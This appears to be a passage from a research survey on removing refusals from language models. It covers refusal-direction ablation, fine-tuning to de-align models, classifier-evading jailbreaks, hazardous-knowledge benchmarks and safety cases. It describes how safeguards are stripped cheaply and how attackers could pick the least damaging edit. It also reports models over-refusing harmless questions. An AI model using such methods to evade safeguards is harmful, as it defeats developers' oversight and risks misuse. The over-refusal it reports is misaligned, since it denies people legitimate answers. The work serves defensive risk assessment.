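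Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the refusal direction was the horizontal axis, *r* = (1, 0). An activation of *x* = (3, 4) extends 3 units along *r*, so the edit turns it into (0, 4).

Now suppose that a later part of the model uses some ability by taking the dot product of the activation with another arrow of length 1, *a*. After the edit, the result is

*a* · *x*′ = *a* · *x* − (*a* · *r*)(*r* · *x*)

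If *a* is (0, 1), it is perpendicular to *r*, so *a* · *r* is zero. The result is 4 both before and after the edit, so the edit does not affect this ability. If *a* is (0.6, 0.8), it partly overlaps with *r*, and the edit reduces the result from 5 to 3.2, a loss of 36%.

Overlap should be rare if abilities lie in directions unrelated to refusal, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But some abilities may be related to refusal. For example, a model might use some of the same features to judge whether a request is acceptable and whether a step in an argument is sound. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the edit reduces capability.

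### Knowledge tests and short calculations

Arditi and colleagues tested each model before and after the edit. The table shows the largest model from each family, with the original score first.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
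| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

No score on MMLU, ARC or GSM8K changed by more than 1.5 points, and there were about as many gains as losses. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell for every model, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which Arditi and colleagues suggest are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The drop may therefore reflect a change in how the models treat these subjects more than a loss of knowledge.

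These tests could have missed some damage. Arditi and colleagues followed a public leaderboard in leaving out the formatting that normally marks where the user's message ends and the chat model's reply begins, so the scores don't directly measure how well the edited models work as assistants. Arditi and colleagues also consider each of their measures of coherence flawed.

More recent models show the same stability on MMLU. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied whether models can recognise afterwards that an attack had written the start of their answer. They removed the refusal direction from six models and checked the effect on 1,000 MMLU questions. They also repeated the edit with a random direction to see how much any such edit would change the score.

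| Model | Original score | Change in points, refusal direction removed | Change in points, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The largest change was a 2.1-point drop for Qwen3 32B. Removing a random direction barely changed that model's score, which is a slight hint that the refusal direction mattered. However, a score based on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the drop could also be due to chance.

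In this test, the models had to answer immediately, in at most four tokens, and the program took the first A, B, C or D as the answer. The scores may depend partly on whether a model produces a letter that quickly. Qwen3 14B scored 64.8% here but 75.6% on a different sample of 500 MMLU questions in the same paper, with the same scoring rules. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone.

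The paper's other results also suggest that a model can change greatly while its MMLU score barely changes. For Gemma 3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues could not find a direction that removed refusals without also disturbing replies to harmless requests. They conclude that the edit removed a substantial amount of ordinary behaviour, yet the MMLU score changed by only 0.1 points. Removing a random direction from Qwen3 14B also affected how it described its own answers. When an attack had written the start of an answer, the original model later described the answer as intended 42.1% of the time. After the random edits, this rose to 87.6% on average, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points.

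### Results that depend on the edit

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares several ways of making the edit, which hobbyists call "abliteration". The wider comparison covered sixteen models, but only three had benchmark scores from both before and after the edit. Young edited each of these three models in three ways. The table gives each model's original score and, in brackets, the range of changes in percentage points across its three edited versions.

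| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.44% (−0.49 to −0.01) | 44.58% (−4.47 to −0.23) | 77.84% (−0.22 to +0.15) |
| Mistral 7B | 59.74% (−0.76 to −0.28) | 48.52% (−0.91 to −0.15) | 83.28% (−0.16 to +0.08) |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 68.02% (−1.56 to −0.03) | 70.89% (−18.81 to +1.51) | 78.62% (−1.54 to −0.16) |

Scores on the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, changed by less than 1.6 points in every case, but scores on GSM8K changed by up to 18.81 points. The largest change was in Yi, whose accuracy fell from 70.89% to 52.08%, a relative loss of 26.5%. This drop is many times the standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain it. Some of the drop may be due to answer formatting, because Young counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected form exactly.

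Yi had both the largest loss and the largest gain on GSM8K, depending on the edit. One edit reduced its accuracy by a quarter, while the other two changed its score by no more than about 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Someone who tested only one of the three could have concluded either that editing greatly reduces Yi's mathematical accuracy or that it doesn't reduce it at all.

The damaging edit came from an automated search for settings that removed refusals while changing replies to harmless prompts as little as possible. The change was measured only at the first token of each reply, using *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the edited model's probabilities differ from the original's. Young treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation. DeepSeek had a value of 0.043 but lost 4.47 points on GSM8K. Mistral had a much higher value of 0.317 and lost only 0.15 points,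 while Yi was in between at 0.248 and lost the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but evidently a model can start its replies almost as before and still lose several points on GSM8K.

### Losses in reasoning models

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) removed a refusal direction from four models that reason at length before they answer: Qwen3 8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that reward long reasoning: AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard.

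The edited models scored lower than the originals on 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Scores typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so a model that originally scored 60% would drop to between 42% and 57%. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this degradation "non-negligible", in contrast to the minimal effect Arditi and colleagues found in models that answer without long reasoning.

The individual drops are imprecise. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than 3 points. The consistency of the drops is better evidence of an effect. If the edit made no difference and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of 12 would fall only about 2% of the time. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because each model's three scores come from the same edit, and one bad edit could lower all three.

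Some edited models also failed to finish their reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues made two versions of the edit for each model, using two estimates of the refusal direction. On harmful prompts, the original gpt-oss-20b left 2.4% of its chains of thought unfinished. This rose to 4.1% with one version of the edit and 39.9% with the other, as the model got stuck in loops or wrote gibberish. The benchmark scores come from the version with the 4.1% rate, so unfinished reasoning probably explains only a small part of the lower scores. However, hard mathematics problems need longer chains of thought and may cause more failures than harmful prompts.

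### Why short answers may hide damage

When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, it only has to give the right option a higher probability than any of the other three. If an edit lowers that probability from 70% to 50%, the model still chooses correctly and the score doesn't change.

A long chain of thought, like an agent's task with many steps, gives an edit many more chances to cause a serious mistake. The edit acts on every token, and the model builds on the tokens it has already written. If an edit added a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a four-token answer would almost never suffer, but a 10,000-token chain of thought would go wrong about 18% of the time. Reasoning may also be fragile for other reasons, since benchmarks that depend more on it also tended to lose more accuracy under prompt attacks.

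This explanation fits the order of the results. Scores barely changed on MMLU with immediate answers, changed a lot on GSM8K under one edit, and mostly fell on the tests with the longest reasoning. On this account, the change in score depends on how much the model has to write before it answers, not on whether the test is multiple choice, since GPQA Diamond is also multiple choice.

However, the studies differ in more than the length of the answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues used different kinds of models, harder questions and their own estimates of the refusal direction. They and Nguyen and colleagues both tested Qwen3 8B, but each team made its own edit. Longer reasoning also doesn't always expose a loss. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that refusal in larger Qwen3 models spans several directions. When Winninger removed them, MMLU scores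 with full reasoning held steady for the 8B model but fell for the 14B model, for unknown reasons.

A cleaner test would ask a single edited model the same questions twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing it to reason first. If the edit lowered the score with reasoning more than the score without it, differences in model, questions or edit could not explain the gap.

### Overlap or an imprecise edit

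If long reasoning does expose real damage, the damage could have two causes. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal and general capability are partly entangled, meaning that some of what the model needs for reasoning lies along the refusal direction. Young similarly suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap. If so, even a perfect edit would lower capability. The edit may instead have been imprecise, because researchers only have an estimate of the refusal direction, and a poor estimate may remove something unrelated to refusal.

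The two-dimensional example shows how similar these can look. Suppose refusal lies exactly along the horizontal axis and an ability exactly along the vertical one, so they don't overlap. If someone mistakenly removes the direction (0.8, 0.6), an activation of (0, 4), which contains only the ability, becomes (−1.92, 2.56). The ability falls by 36%, as it did in the earlier example, where the edit was exact but the ability overlapped with refusal. A benchmark would show the same drop in both cases.

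The refusals that remain after the edit may help to tell them apart. The mistaken edit would remove only 64% of a signal lying entirely along the true refusal direction, so it would do more damage and leave more refusals. The reasoning models fit this description, because the edit lowered their scores and removed their refusals less reliably than it had in earlier chat models. Young found a similar pattern in eight models edited with the automated search. The models whose first tokens changed most also tended to keep the most refusals, with a correlation of 0.87. But this could also happen if refusal in some models is spread over several directions, or if the search had to edit some models more heavily because their refusals were harder to remove.

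The strongest evidence for imprecision is that different edits to the same model did very different amounts of damage. With gpt-oss-20b, two versions of the edit were about equally good at getting answers to requests the model had refused, with average StrongREJECT scores of 0.52 and 0.56. Yet one left about ten times as many chains of thought unfinished as the other, so at least that part of the damage was not necessary for removing refusals. Arditi and colleagues also describe their own way of estimating the direction as "likely not optimal".

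Yi's results give only uncertain support for the same conclusion. Two of the three edits left its mathematical performance intact, but they may also have left more of its refusals in place than the third did. Young reports the remaining refusals only for the third edit, which damaged mathematical performance and after which Yi still refused 25 of 100 harmful prompts. Young acknowledges that a fair comparison would match the edits by how many refusals they remove.

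Refusal may still be entangled with capability, particularly long reasoning. Random error alone is unlikely to explain losses in 10 of 12 cases across four models, but a systematic error in the method could. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not repeat their tests with random directions, so their results can't show whether the losses are specific to refusal or whether any edit of this kind harms long reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues did make random edits, but they measured capability only on MMLU with immediate answers, which doesn't test long reasoning.

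Researchers could separate the explanations by making many edits to the same reasoning model, keeping those that remove nearly all refusals, and comparing their scores on long problems. If at least one of these edits preserved the original model's scores, the losses from the others would be due to imprecision. If all of them lowered the scores by a similar amount, and random edits of the same strength did not, entanglement would be the better explanation.

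An attacker could run much the same search without caring about the explanation. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing, so, as with fine-tuning, the attacker could make several versions and keep the best. That version will probably perform about as well as the original on knowledge questions and short calculations. The 5–30% losses on long reasoning come from one way of making the edit, so they are weak evidence of how much capability the best available edit would preserve.

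## Base models and de-aligned chat models on hazardous-knowledge questions

Someone who can download a chat model can often download its base model too, which learned from the same pretraining data and has no refusal training to remove. Whether they gain anything by de-aligning the chat model depends on whether the base model, the chat model, or the chat model with its refusals removed shows the most hazardous knowledge. No study appears to have tested matched versions of all three on the same hazardous questions. Several studies compare two of them, and their results depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions.

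### How the format affects the score

The usual way of scoring WMDP never asks the model for a written reply. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes it, the program shows the model a question with four options and takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer:

answer = the option *k* with the highest *p*(*k* | question and options)

Suppose a chat model gives 95% of its probability to the opening words of a refusal, 3% to the letter B and 2% to the other three letters combined. A user would see a refusal, but the program compares only the four letters and records B. This format can therefore measure what a model knows even if it would refuse to answer.

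When a test requires the model to write its answer, a refusal counts as a mistake. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained the open chat model Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions. Its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 79.2% to 1.9%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so most of the drop must come from refusals rather than lost knowledge.

Base models don't refuse, but testers usually need to put worked examples in the prompt to get answers from them. Examples matter less if the pretraining data already contained many questions with answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) included such material in the final stage of pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter base model. Further training on a large set of multiple-choice questions raised the model's score on a harder subset of WMDP biology questions only from 43.6% to 45.6%,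 so unfamiliarity with the format had evidently not lowered its score much.

Multiple-choice scores also partly measure test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. On 405 of the 1,273 questions, three models all chose the correct answer after seeing only the options. Removing these questions left a "robust" set of 868.

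O'Brien and colleagues also tested models with the options hidden. For each possible answer, the program calculates how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the question:

score(*k*) = (1/*n*ₖ) × Σ log *p*(token *j* of answer *k* | question and earlier tokens)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of tokens in answer *k*, and dividing by it keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on all the questions, 64.6% on the robust set and 46.3% with the options hidden.

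Open-ended questions are harder than multiple-choice ones because the model has to recall the answer and put it into words. Before the added refusal training, the Qwen model that Lee and colleagues used got 42.7% of the WMDP biology questions right in the open-ended format, compared with 79.2% in multiple choice. It refused only 0.5% of the open-ended questions, so refusals explain almost none of the gap. Guessing explains some of it, since a model that knew 72% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 79%. Much of the gap between 72% and 42.7% probably remains because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Some WMDP questions also make little sense without their options, and O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 of these when they hid the options.

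Changing the format of the questions doesn't make them a better proxy for danger. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions.

### What the difference consists of

Chat training changes a base model in several ways before anyone removes its refusals. Let *B* be the base model's score and *H* the score of a helpful-only model with the same instruction and reasoning training as the chat model. Let *C* be the chat model's score and *D* the score after de-alignment. The difference between the de-aligned model and the base model is then

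*D* − *B* = gain from training − alignment tax − loss from removing refusals

where the gain is *H* − *B*, the alignment tax is *H* − *C*, and the loss from removing refusals is *C* − *D*. The table gives invented scores for two kinds of question.

| Version (invented scores) | Recall questions | Problems with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (*B*) | 60 | 40 |
| Helpful-only model (*H*) | 61 | 58 |
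| Chat model, if it answers everything (*C*) | 59 | 55 |
| De-aligned model (*D*) | 58 | 52 |

On the recall questions, the de-aligned model scores 2 points lower than the base model (1 − 2 − 1 = −2). On the longer problems, it scores 12 points higher (18 − 3 − 3 = 12). The losses are similar for both types of question, so which model does better depends on the gain from training.

This calculation works only if refusals don't affect the chat model's score. Suppose the chat model refused 60% of the longer problems and the tester counted refusals as mistakes. Its score would drop from 55 to 22. The alignment tax would then appear to be 36 points, and removing the refusals would appear to add 30. The total would still be 12 points, but the tester would have mistaken refusals for a large loss of ability.

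Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only model, so they usually can't measure *H*. They can still measure *C* − *B*, which combines the gain with the alignment tax, and *D* − *C*, which is the effect of removing refusals.

### Base and chat versions on the same questions

O'Brien and colleagues tested two base models and their chat versions on WMDP biology. Each cell gives the base model's accuracy first.

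| Model | All questions | Answerable without the question | Robust set | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% → 66.38% | 86.67% → 87.65% | 58.29% → 56.45% | 42.94% → 45.35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% → 63.86% | 79.51% → 85.68% | 52.42% → 53.69% | 36.15% → 38.10% |

On the full test, chat training raised Gemma's score by 2.8 points and lowered the other model's by 0.9. About 70% of Gemma's gain came from questions that models can answer without reading them, although these make up less than a third of the test. Chat training may therefore have improved Gemma's test-taking more than its knowledge of biology. When the answer options were hidden, both chat models scored about 2 points higher than their base models. Each score has a standard error of about 1 to 2 points, so the base and chat versions may have about the same biology knowledge.

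The ranking can also change with the question format. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tulu 3 8B chat model on the same base model as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model. Meta's model scored 3.2 points higher on the robust set, but Tulu scored 3.5 points higher with the answer options hidden.

Differences were much larger in a test of exact recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked four open models for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5% of the correct figure. Both base and chat models completed sentences such as "The area of X is", and the chat models also answered in their usual chat format. Khalil and Mourad collected 8 to 12 answers to each question and scored the most common one. The last column shows how often at least one answer was correct.

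| Model | Base, completing | Chat, in chat format | Chat, completing | Right at least once, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% → 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% → 87% |

The 8-point gaps in the last two rows could be due to chance, but the gaps for Gemma 3 are far too large for that. The chat format doesn't explain them either, because the chat versions did no better when completing sentences.

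Khalil and Mourad conclude that Gemma 3 27B forgot facts during chat training, but their evidence doesn't quite show this. Chat models tend to give less varied answers than base models, so a fact could still be in the weights but be too unlikely to appear in a dozen attempts. Briefly fine-tuning the chat model on other facts would show whether the missing ones came back. The results also don't separate the effects of refusal training from those of the rest of chat training, and models have no reason to refuse questions about the size of a lake.

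If chat training also weakens exact recall in hazardous subjects, a de-aligned model could be less reliable than its base model on precise details, and a multiple-choice test might not detect this. The WMDP scores with hidden options show no sign of such a loss, but that test only requires the model to assign the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones.

Chat models usually do better on tests that require following instructions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how well models know real-world statistics, found that chat models matched or beat their base models overall in every family it compared. It could not compare Phi-4 with its base model, which Microsoft had withheld over safety concerns. On some tasks, the base model scored zero and the chat model scored higher. A zero may mean that the base model couldn't give an answer in the required form,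 even if it had some of the knowledge. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) warns that such comparisons also depend on the grader and on how the tester samples answers.

### Why the base model is not a ceiling

Reinforcement learning on long solutions can make a model better at solving problems. The model may not learn any new facts this way, but it gets better at combining the facts it has and at catching its own mistakes. A later version could therefore beat the base model's best possible score, which would be impossible if chat training only taught a model when to answer.

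Some models let the user turn this long reasoning on or off. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares both settings. Qwen3 32B scored 68.2% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning and 53.5% without. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, it scored 76.7% with reasoning and 33.3% without. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning and 67.7% without.

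These gaps don't measure the effect of reasoning training exactly, because the model had that training in both settings. The work on Olmo 3 also showed that a base model can reason to some extent if its prompt gives it the right start. Still, a base model's score when it answers immediately is a poor upper limit for the score of a version trained to reason at length.

The base model may be close to a ceiling on WMDP, which mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning before answering barely helped the Claude models on WMDP's biology questions. A tester who used only WMDP might therefore find the base and de-aligned models equally capable even if the de-aligned one was much better at solving problems.

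An attacker can also add ability while removing refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on biology tasks with a web browser. They attribute its higher scores partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater skill in biology. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP would not be a fair test of that version.

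### The FAR.AI experiment

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published the clearest comparison of models with and without refusals on hazardous questions. They fine-tuned five of Meta's Llama 3 chat models on a small set of harmful requests with detailed answers. They call the resulting models "helpful-only", but in this report's terms they are de-aligned.

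Bowen and colleagues tested both versions on the chemistry part of WMDP, which has 408 questions according to *ICCU*. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended ones resembling realistic dangerous requests, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. Each table cell gives the original model's result first.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended refusals | Open-ended accuracy | Refusals on AdvBench |
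|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% | 15% → 5% | 98% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% | 18% → 8% | 99% → 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 18% → 15% | 99% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 15% → 15% | 85% → 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 15% → 23% | 69% → 5% |

Multiple-choice accuracy changed by at most 2 points after fine-tuning, which is within the margin of error. The two smallest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing both before and after, so their results tell us little. The results for the other three are good evidence that fine-tuning preserved the knowledge that multiple-choice questions measure.

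After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 70B refused 8% of the open-ended questions, down from 46%, but its accuracy stayed at 15%. If refusals had been hiding correct answers, accuracy should have gone up. The model might have known few of the answers, or fine-tuning might have made it worse at explaining them.

Bowen and colleagues doubt the open-ended scores and trust the multiple-choice ones more. They point out that their automated evaluator sometimes credited a model with more correct answers than its refusals left room for. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, refused 84% of the questions but got 18% right. The original Llama 3.1 8B's score is also suspicious. The model refused 80% of the questions and got 18% right, so it would have correctly answered nine in ten of those it attempted, yet it scored only 54% in multiple choice. There were also only 39 questions, so each one changes a score by about 2.6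 points. The experiment therefore can't show whether the de-aligned models lost any ability to write a correct answer.

Refusals can also make a chat model appear to have no knowledge on open-ended tests. On a free-response biology test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. The version trained on biology tasks scored higher than human experts on the same test.

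### Putting the comparisons together

On WMDP multiple-choice questions, chat training lowered one small model's score by 0.9 points and raised another's by 2.8. Removing refusals lowered the scores of the three informative Llama models by 0 to 2 points. If both results held for a single model, its de-aligned version would score within about 3 points of its base model.

This estimate is rough because the base models answered biology questions while the de-aligned models answered chemistry questions, and the sampling errors in the two comparisons add up. Both studies include the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, but neither reports a score for its base model. The estimate is most plausible for models that answer without long reasoning, and it applies only to recognising the right answer in a list.

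A base model may do better than a de-aligned chat model at exact recall, if the results for lakes and other places carry over to hazardous subjects. The de-aligned model is probably better at open-ended plans and problems with many steps, because it has learned to follow instructions and may have learned to reason. Both expectations come from tests on harmless subjects.

Researchers could compare base and de-aligned chat models directly by using a model whose base and chat versions are both public, such as Olmo 3. They would make several de-aligned versions, give every version the same questions in each format, and look for the best way to prompt each one. Adding a helpful-only model would let them separate the alignment tax from the gain from chat training.

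### What real safety training costs

The FAR.AI results limit how large one kind of alignment tax could be. If Meta's safety training had suppressed chemistry knowledge in a way that fine-tuning could undo, fine-tuning should have raised multiple-choice accuracy, and it didn't. OpenAI's researchers similarly report that training gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing could leave its GPQA score about the same.

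A comparison with the base model can show whether safety training permanently erased knowledge, which neither these results nor the jailbreak tax can show. The small differences that O'Brien and colleagues found make a large permanent loss of WMDP knowledge unlikely, unless the rest of chat training offset it. Chat training as a whole can greatly reduce recall, as it did in Gemma 3, but there is no evidence that safety training caused those losses.

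Many apparent alignment taxes are refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on questions about cultural attitudes in 16 countries. The chat models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, a difference the paper calls a "safety tax". This difference grew with each stage of chat training in the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 families. On some questions, a model refused even though its internal probabilities matched survey data from real people. The model evidently still had the information, so it had lost the willingness to answer rather than the capability.

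Refusals can greatly lower a model's benchmark score. Refusal training by Lee and colleagues cut the Qwen model's average score on selected MMLU subjects from 79.7% to 47.9%, but the trained model was refusing many harmless questions, including 97 of the 166 on virology. On the open-ended version of the virology questions, the original model refused none and got 34.3% right. The refusal-trained model refused 48.2% and got 21.7% right, or about 42% of those it attempted. It may have attempted easier questions, but there is no sign that it knew less. The training method was experimental, and developers' safety training usually interferes much less with harmless questions.

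### Knowledge the model never learned

The comparisons so far assume that the base model learned the hazardous material in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when it hasn't. They used a list of technical terms to find documents related to biological threats, removed them from the pretraining data, and trained models from scratch on the rest. The strong filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. The weak filter used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology.

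| Pretraining data | All questions | Answerable without the question | Robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The filtered models scored about 9 points lower on the robust set, and roughly at chance when the options were hidden. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one. Practice with multiple-choice questions raised both models' robust scores by about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format alone does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

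These models had no refusal training, so the study could not test what happens when someone removes refusals from a filtered chat model. Brief fine-tuning or editing makes a model willing to use what it knows, so the filtered model should become willing to answer but would have to make up anything it had never learned.

A low score alone doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. *The WMDP Benchmark* reported that *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, also brought a 7-billion-parameter model's WMDP scores close to chance. To test whether knowledge was hidden or missing, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, but it did not improve the filtered models. Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model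 so much about biological threats, so the knowledge must still have been there.

An attacker could try to teach a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of related biology papers and found that the models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. They acknowledge that this is not a very large amount of training, and that someone able to do it could probably do more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker could also avoid training, because the filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A search tool could therefore supply some of what a model never learned.

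Reducing the amount of hazardous material in pretraining data may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Its researchers expected the model to do worse on biology than o4-mini, whose data they had not reduced in the same way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well. The two models differ in other ways, which could have hidden an effect of the data reduction. But a fact that appears in many documents will usually remain in the dataset after half of them are removed, so a model can still learn it.

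## How developers account for retained capability in risk assessments

Before releasing a model, a developer must decide how strong its safeguards need to be, which depends partly on how much capability an attacker could get from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a helpful-only model scores 70% on a test of hazardous knowledge and the developer treats any score above 60% as dangerous. If every jailbreak removed at least 15% of the model's accuracy, an attacker could score at most 59.5%, and the developer might accept weaker safeguards. If the loss could be as small as 5%, an attacker could score 66.5%, and the developer would need safeguards strong enough to prevent jailbreaks.

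Developers can set out such reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Bowen and colleagues distinguish two common kinds: inability arguments, which show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities even without safeguards, and control arguments, which show that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. A developer who relied on the jailbreak tax would instead argue that the model has dangerous capabilities and some attacks bypass its safeguards, but that those attacks make its answers too poor to matter.

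### Reasons to assume some loss

Attackers can't always use the jailbreak that preserves the most capability. Zhu and colleagues note that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks, which tend to lower accuracy more. The few jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's classifier in their test reduced capability by widely varying amounts. The table covers the three models that the classifier protects, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Its evasion rates come from harmful biology prompts, and its capability losses from harmless test questions.

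| Attack | Share of exchanges the classifier let through | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that evades the classifier | 92–100% | under 5% |
| The most successful injected instructions | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Some complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most others | close to 0% | varies widely |

An attacker who had only the ciphers would get a much weaker model. Finding a better attack takes skill, time or money, so a developer could reasonably expect many attackers to settle for a poor one.

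The other evidence for discounting the capability of jailbroken models comes from weaker models and longer tasks. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on average, and jailbroken agents did much worse in the preliminary test on biology tasks. The agent result matters if serious harm takes many steps.

### Why Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on it

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making answers much worse. They also say that risk assessments should not discount the help a jailbroken model could give unless someone has tested the specific model, jailbreak and task.

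Their main evidence is the first row of the table. Because the attacker chooses the jailbreak, a developer should plan for the one that gets through at the smallest loss:

capability to plan for = capability without a jailbreak × (1 − smallest loss among attacks that get through)

A developer who had tested only the ciphers might have assumed that attackers would lose about a third of the model's capability, but a skilled attacker could have kept more than 95% of it.

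Zhu and colleagues looked for evidence that a better classifier would force even the automated attack to reduce accuracy more, as a developer might hope. They tested 135 versions of the attack text, all from a single run of the search, on Sonnet 4.5 with GPQA Diamond questions. The classifier's suspicion score for a version had almost no correlation with how much that version reduced accuracy (−0.07).

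That result is weakest for the versions that matter most, because only 6 of the 135 were in the group the classifier rated least suspicious. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew six versions from each group, the correlation averaged almost zero but ranged from −0.42 to 0.37. The data therefore give no sign that better evasion reduces capability, but a moderate reduction could easily go undetected.

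The agent result is also weak support for a discount, since those attacks were poorly adapted to agents. A measured loss applies only to the attacks tested, and a better attack may appear after release. A developer who wrongly assumes a large loss may also leave a dangerous model poorly protected, which is a worse mistake than wrongly assuming no loss and building safeguards the model didn't need.

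Zhu and colleagues allow a discount based on tests of a specific combination. This discount is easiest to defend when the model is weak and the attacker has few resources. For a strong model facing skilled attackers, it is sensible to start by assuming that the attacker gets almost all of the helpful-only model's capability.

### Testing before and after safeguards

A developer that assumes a model loses no capability when jailbroken or de-aligned needs to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies report safety tests of the model before and after adding safeguards.

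Testing a helpful-only version estimates what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, whether through a jailbreak, a fine-tuning service or stolen weights. Testing the released version shows how well the safeguards work against known attacks, but it gives only a lower bound on the possible harm because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

Bowen and colleagues combine the two results into four cases, each calling for a different decision.

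| | Released model refuses consistently | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
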